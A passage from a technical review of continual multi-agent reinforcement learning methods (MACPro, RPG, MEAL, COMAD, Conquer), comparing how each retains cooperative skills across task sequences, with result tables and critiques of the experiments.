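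Twenty probing episodes are plenty for a few heads but may be too few for many. The chance that the episodes never use a particular head is 0.3% with four heads and 36% with 20.

The agents also choose separately, so they might pick different heads. If each of 13 agents independently had a 95% chance of choosing correctly, all 13 would be correct only about half the time. Their errors probably coincide more often than independent errors would, since the agents all take part in the same episodes.

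### How well MACPro remembers

Yuan and colleagues added MACPro to three standard methods for training teams: value decomposition networks (VDN), QMIX and QPLEX. All three combine the agents' separate value estimates into one estimate for the team, in increasingly flexible ways. In the foraging sequence, two agents had to reach food that appeared in a different one of five places in each task. In Predator-Prey, three predators chased prey that might run away, keep still, approach them or move at random. The average scores after the last task were:

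| Training method | Foraging, plain | Foraging, with MACPro | Predator-Prey, plain | Predator-Prey, with MACPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| QMIX | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| QPLEX | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

A team that always succeeded at one of the five food positions and always failed at the other four would score 0.20. The plain foraging scores therefore suggest that each team retained little beyond its latest task.

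MACPro did about as well as a version that was always given the correct head, and better than weight consolidation and replay. It also beat OWL, an earlier method that keeps one head per task and finds the right one by trying them and comparing rewards. As with Macop, choosing heads at random gave very poor results.

In the foraging ablations, choosing the right head again mattered most. Without training the local encoders to match the full one, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.27. Removing the prediction objective lowered it to 0.81, and removing the objective that separates tasks, from both the full and the local encoders, lowered it to 0.73. Replacing the weighted combination of estimates with a plain average lowered it to 0.85. Margins of error were between 0.05 and 0.18 for most versions, so only the drop to 0.27 is clear. The full method was not completely reliable. On the third food position,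 it averaged 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.40, which is what one complete failure in five runs would produce.

In a longer Predator-Prey sequence, MACPro used four heads for ten tasks and did at least as well as a version with ten heads. The codes formed four clusters. Since the shorter sequence had four kinds of prey behaviour, the ten tasks may have been variations on those four. A sequence in which every task was of a new kind would need many more heads.

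Yuan and colleagues also tested each team on 20 tasks it had never trained on, and MACPro did best. The Predator-Prey tasks were only slightly new, with sizes, speeds and other quantities changed by between 0.01 and 0.03. The foraging tests were harder, with new food positions and some larger grids, and the StarCraft tests changed the number of units or how far they could see. Yuan and colleagues call these tests zero-shot, but a team that plays 20 probing episodes first is doing something closer to few-shot coordination. The members of each team had also trained together.

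During training, the designer specifies when the task changes, so MACPro doesn't have to detect this itself. Removing this information would be difficult, because the method uses task labels to separate the codes and saves a copy of the shared layers at each change.

### Battles with different numbers of units

When a team goes from a battle with six enemies to one with nine, each agent has more units to observe and more targets to choose from. An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so it can't handle both battles. Yao et al. designed a method called RPG to deal with this. (The initials come from "relation patterns", its term for how an agent's surroundings affect its decisions.)

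RPG first uses attention, a way of combining any number of items into a summary of fixed size. The agent's own features produce a query q, and each other unit j produces a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The summary is

Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ, where wⱼ is proportional to exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

and d is a scaling constant. Suppose an agent sees two enemies whose scores inside the exponential are 2 and 0. The weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If a third enemy appears with a score of 0, they become 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the summary has the same length as before. RPG makes one summary for teammates and another for the remaining units, and encourages the agent to concentrate on a few of each. MACPro also uses attention in its StarCraft tests, so this part is not what sets RPG apart.

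RPG differs mainly in how it turns the summaries into actions. Yao et al. found that similar summaries arise in different battles but call for different decisions. For example, concentrating fire on the same few enemies can win a battle of eight against nine but lose one of five against six. RPG therefore gives each task its own list of numbers, called an embedding, from which a hypernetwork generates the network's decision layers. One set of layers scores fixed actions such as moving. Another scores attacks one enemy at a time, so it works for any number of enemies.

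To keep the hypernetwork from forgetting how to produce the layers for old battles, RPG adds the penalty

λ/(c − 1) · Σ ‖H(eⱼ) − H_old(eⱼ)‖²,

where c is the number of the current task, eⱼ is the embedding of earlier task j, and H_old is the hypernetwork as it was before the current task. The sum runs over all earlier tasks. In the earlier two-partner example, the penalty would hold the output for partner A near b = 3 while the hypernetwork learned to produce b = −3 for partner B. It needs only the old embeddings and a copy of the hypernetwork, with no recordings.

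RPG protects the attention layers with a penalty similar to weight consolidation, but estimates each weight's importance from how much the error would change if that weight were zero. It multiplies the penalty by the team's normalised return in its first episodes on the new task, so the weights stay closer to their old values when the team is already doing well and can move more freely when it is doing badly. This helps with difficult new tasks, but it protects old skills least when the network is likely to change the most.

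Yao et al. used RPG to train a team on four battles in sequence: five units against six, 12 against 12, five against five, and eight against nine. The team reached win rates of 0.875, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.91. Replacing the generated decision layers with ordinary ones cut the win rate in the last battle to 0.59. Removing the penalty on the attention layers raised it to 0.95, but the team quickly got worse at the first battle once training on the second began. RPG learned the last battle faster than MACPro and used 112,000 weights, compared with MACPro's 377,000. These results come from only three runs.

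The same teams then fought five battles that had not appeared in training. Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), one of the two methods Yao et al. compared with RPG here, protects the weights that most affect a network's output. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Battle | RPG | Weight consolidation (EWC) | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 86.5 | 47.7 | 91.6 |
| 8 against 8 | 100 | 95.3 | 99.6 |
| 10 against 10 | 100 | 87.3 | 99.6 |
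| 10 against 11 | 90.3 | 89.8 | 63.1 |
| 15 against 15 | 96.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |

RPG's advantage over MAS is clear in only two battles, 10 against 11 and 15 against 15. The comparison leaves out MACPro, RPG's closest competitor. Yao et al. acknowledge that RPG handles only teams whose members all have the same abilities. MACPro's StarCraft tests included a sequence with two types of unit.

### From ten kitchens to a hundred

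Sequences of four or five tasks are too short to show whether a method can keep learning. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that generates new Overcooked kitchens on demand. Easy kitchens are six or seven squares across. The hardest are ten or eleven squares across and often divided, so cooks must pass ingredients over counters. On one graphics processor, training on one kitchen takes about two minutes, and a sequence of 100 takes around four hours.

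A score of 1 in MEAL means as many soups as a single efficient cook could deliver, so anything higher requires cooperation. The cooks learn together, and the program always tells them which kitchen they are in. Tomilin and colleagues compared plain sequential training with seven continual-learning methods. Three of these are new here: an online version of MAS, which combines its importance values over time; ER-ACE, a form of replay that treats old and new data differently; and PackNet, which reserves some of the network's weights for each task and then freezes them. The results for 20 kitchens were:

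| Method | Score, easy | Score, medium | Score, hard | Forgetting, easy | Forgetting, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| EWC, offline | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| EWC, online | 1.61 | 1.34 | 1.13 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| MAS | 1.28 | 1.07 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| MAS, online | 1.63 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| A-GEM | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
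| ER-ACE | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| PackNet | 1.75 | 1.38 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Forgetting here is the share of its original score that the team loses, with early losses counting for more. PackNet had the highest average score at every level and forgot nothing. Most methods learned new kitchens more slowly than an untrained network would. In easy kitchens, only A-GEM learned slightly faster, but it forgot a lot.

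How the methods rank can depend on the number of tasks in the sequence. In easy kitchens, offline EWC scored 1.60 after 10 tasks and 0.23 after 100, while online EWC scored 1.55 and 1.45. An experiment with only 10 tasks would have found no important difference between them.

Offline EWC fails because its penalties keep accumulating. Suppose a weight has the same importance, F, in every kitchen. Offline EWC holds that weight in place with a total strength of 9F by the tenth kitchen and 99F by the hundredth. Online EWC multiplies the old total by 0.9 before adding each new value, which gives about 6F by the tenth kitchen and never more than 10F. The team with offline EWC therefore loses much of its ability to learn, though it may still remember its first kitchens well.

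RPG's penalty on its attention layers also adds a term for every earlier task, so it might have the same problem. RPG's adjustment for low returns could help, but four battles are too few to tell. MACPro's penalty refers only to the previous task and doesn't build up this way. Tomilin and colleagues tested neither method. They also didn't run PackNet on 100 kitchens, where an equal division would leave each kitchen 1% of the network's weights.

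Separate policy heads mattered more than any other component in the MEAL ablations. Without them, scores fell to about a third for all three methods tested. Giving the network the kitchen's identity made almost no difference beyond selecting the head. But MACPro's agents have to choose the head themselves, and MEAL's scores would probably be lower if its agents had to do the same by recognising each kitchen.

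The order of tasks may also matter. Teams that first trained on five easy and five medium kitchens scored 0.65 in hard ones, compared with 0.33 for teams that trained only on hard ones. The margins of error overlap, so this result is only suggestive. In another experiment, a team that repeated the same ten easy kitchens ten times learned them about 20% less effectively than the first time, so networks can lose some of their ability to learn even when the tasks are familiar.

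Changing the kitchen's rules lowered scores, though random cooking times or numbers of onions per soup had little effect. Slippery floors or cooks that sometimes repeated their last move lowered scores more. With all four changes together, online EWC's score fell from 1.61 to 1.12 in easy kitchens and from 1.13 to 0.67 in hard ones.

### Bigger teams and changing roles

A second cook helps because one can fill the pots while the other serves. In medium kitchens, online EWC scored 0.97 with one cook, 1.34 with two and 1.43 with three, but only 0.86 with four and 1.03 with five. Forgetting was 0.10 with three cooks, 0.82 with four and 0.69 with five. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that every added agent makes continual learning harder. That is too strong, because forgetting was lower with two cooks than with one. In a game where agents spread out to cover landmarks, forgetting stayed about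 the same or fell slightly as the team grew, perhaps because large teams had learned less to begin with.

Limiting what each cook could do also made cooking harder. When one cook could not pick up plates and the other could not pick up onions, the score with EWC fell from 0.90 to 0.68 in easy kitchens. These roles could switch from one task to the next, so each cook had to remember how to do both jobs. Forcing the cooks to pass items across counters barely affected scores in easy kitchens (1.59 against 1.61) but lowered them from 1.13 to 0.82 in hard ones.

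A team can also keep its score while changing how its members divide the work. To check for this, Tomilin and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the cooks' action probabilities and calculated forgetting for it as they did for soups. With offline EWC in easy kitchens, forgetting was 0.01 for soups but 0.58 for the divergence.

They interpret this as a loss of cooperation, but the measure doesn't show whether the cooks' differences were useful. A team with plain sequential training lost 95% of its soup score in this test, yet scored 0 for forgetting on the new measure. A complete swap of roles would also leave the measure unchanged, because the divergence between two cooks is the same in either order. Such changes may be harmless while the whole team changes together, but they could matter a lot to a human teammate who had learned the old division of work and came back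 a month later.

MEAL has one experiment in which only one of the two cooks learns. This ego agent trained with eight frozen partners in turn, in each of four standard kitchens. Three partners came from BRDiv, and the rest were programs that, for instance, carried only onions or stood still. The ego agent learned to work with each partner, but with plain training it soon forgot how when the next one arrived. It remembered much more with online EWC or online MAS. Separate heads helped these two methods but not plain training, presumably because plain training doesn't protect the shared layers. Training and testing used the same eight partners, so this experiment also measures memory, not coordination with unseen partners.

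### Learning from recordings

A team that can't safely try out new actions may have to learn from recordings. *Offline Multi-agent Continual Cooperation via Skill Partition and Reuse* (2026) presents COMAD, a method for learning from recordings that arrive one task at a time. COMAD compresses the team's recorded behaviour into reusable skills. For each new task, it estimates which existing skills are relevant, uses them to guide learning, and adds new skills where necessary. Its policy has several heads, which keep older skills separate.

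COMAD transferred skills to new tasks and retained old skills better than several other methods in a range of games. Its skill library grows, which is meant to keep new skills from interfering with old ones, a weakness of fixed-size libraries.

As with recordings of a former partner, this data can't show how teammates would respond to moves that nobody recorded.

### Robots that push boxes together

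Researchers have also applied continual coordination to physical robots. *Continual Quadruped Robots Coordination via Semantic Skill Discovery* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, June 2026) presents Conquer, a method for four-legged robots that push objects to a target. Its simulated sequence has 14 tasks: six for one robot, then four for two robots and four for three. The robots push cubes, longer blocks and triangular prisms over flat or rough ground.

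Conquer keeps a shared network frozen and stores each skill as an adapter, a small set of extra weights, with its own output layer. The shared network uses attention to deal with different numbers of teammates. Each new task then involves three steps:

1. A model that can interpret images describes the scene and the goal in words. Conquer turns the description into a list of numbers and finds the stored skill with the most similar description.
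2. The robots copy that skill's adapter and train the copy on the new task.
3. The same image model describes the successful attempts. If this description is close enough to an existing skill's, Conquer updates that skill, and otherwise it stores a new one.

After all 14 tasks, the average success rates over three runs were:

| Method | Final success | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Conquer | 95.6% | 0.0 |
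| Training on all tasks together | 93.5% | – |
| EWC | 86.8% | −1.8 |
| Plain sequential | 67.5% | −31.8 |

Conquer's backward transfer of zero is partly due to its design. The shared network never changes during a new task, so an old skill can get worse only if Conquer updates it or retrieves the wrong one. Joint training had the same training budget, so its lower success rate doesn't mean that learning tasks in sequence is generally better.

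Picking a stored skill at random still gave 73.4% success, although random heads had failed badly in MACPro's tests. Many of the pushing tasks must be similar enough for one skill to work on several of them. Starting each adapter from scratch gave 89.2%, about 6 points less than reusing the closest skill. Wang, Xiao and colleagues also ran the learned skills on teams of real robots, which shows the method can work outside a simulator. As in the other experiments, the robots worked with teammates they had trained with.

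### What the methods store and what the designer tells them

The methods differ most in how much help they get at a change of task:

| Method | What it stores | What it receives when the task changes | Partners unseen in testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACPro | Policy heads, old trajectories and a copy of the shared layers | The moment of change in training; 20 probing episodes in testing | No |
| RPG | Task embeddings, a copy of the hypernetwork, and old weights with their importance | The moment of change and, apparently, which task it is | No |
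| MEAL, new kitchens | Policy heads, plus importance values, recordings or frozen weights, depending on the method | Which kitchen it is, in training and testing | No |
| MEAL, new partners | Usually policy heads, plus importance values | Which partner it is | No, the same eight throughout |
| COMAD | A growing library of skills and several policy heads | Recordings of the new task | Not its aim |
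| Conquer | Adapters and descriptions of skills | An image and a description of the task | No |

An agent with new partners can't count on the same help. Conquer uses an image of the scene, which would show that a box had become a prism but may not distinguish two cooks with opposite habits until they start to move. MACPro's codes come from behaviour, so in principle they could distinguish the cooks after a few episodes. But its agents learned to recognise tasks from episodes in which all their teammates used the same set of heads. A stranger doesn't have those heads, and its unusual moves could make a familiar kitchen look like a new one.
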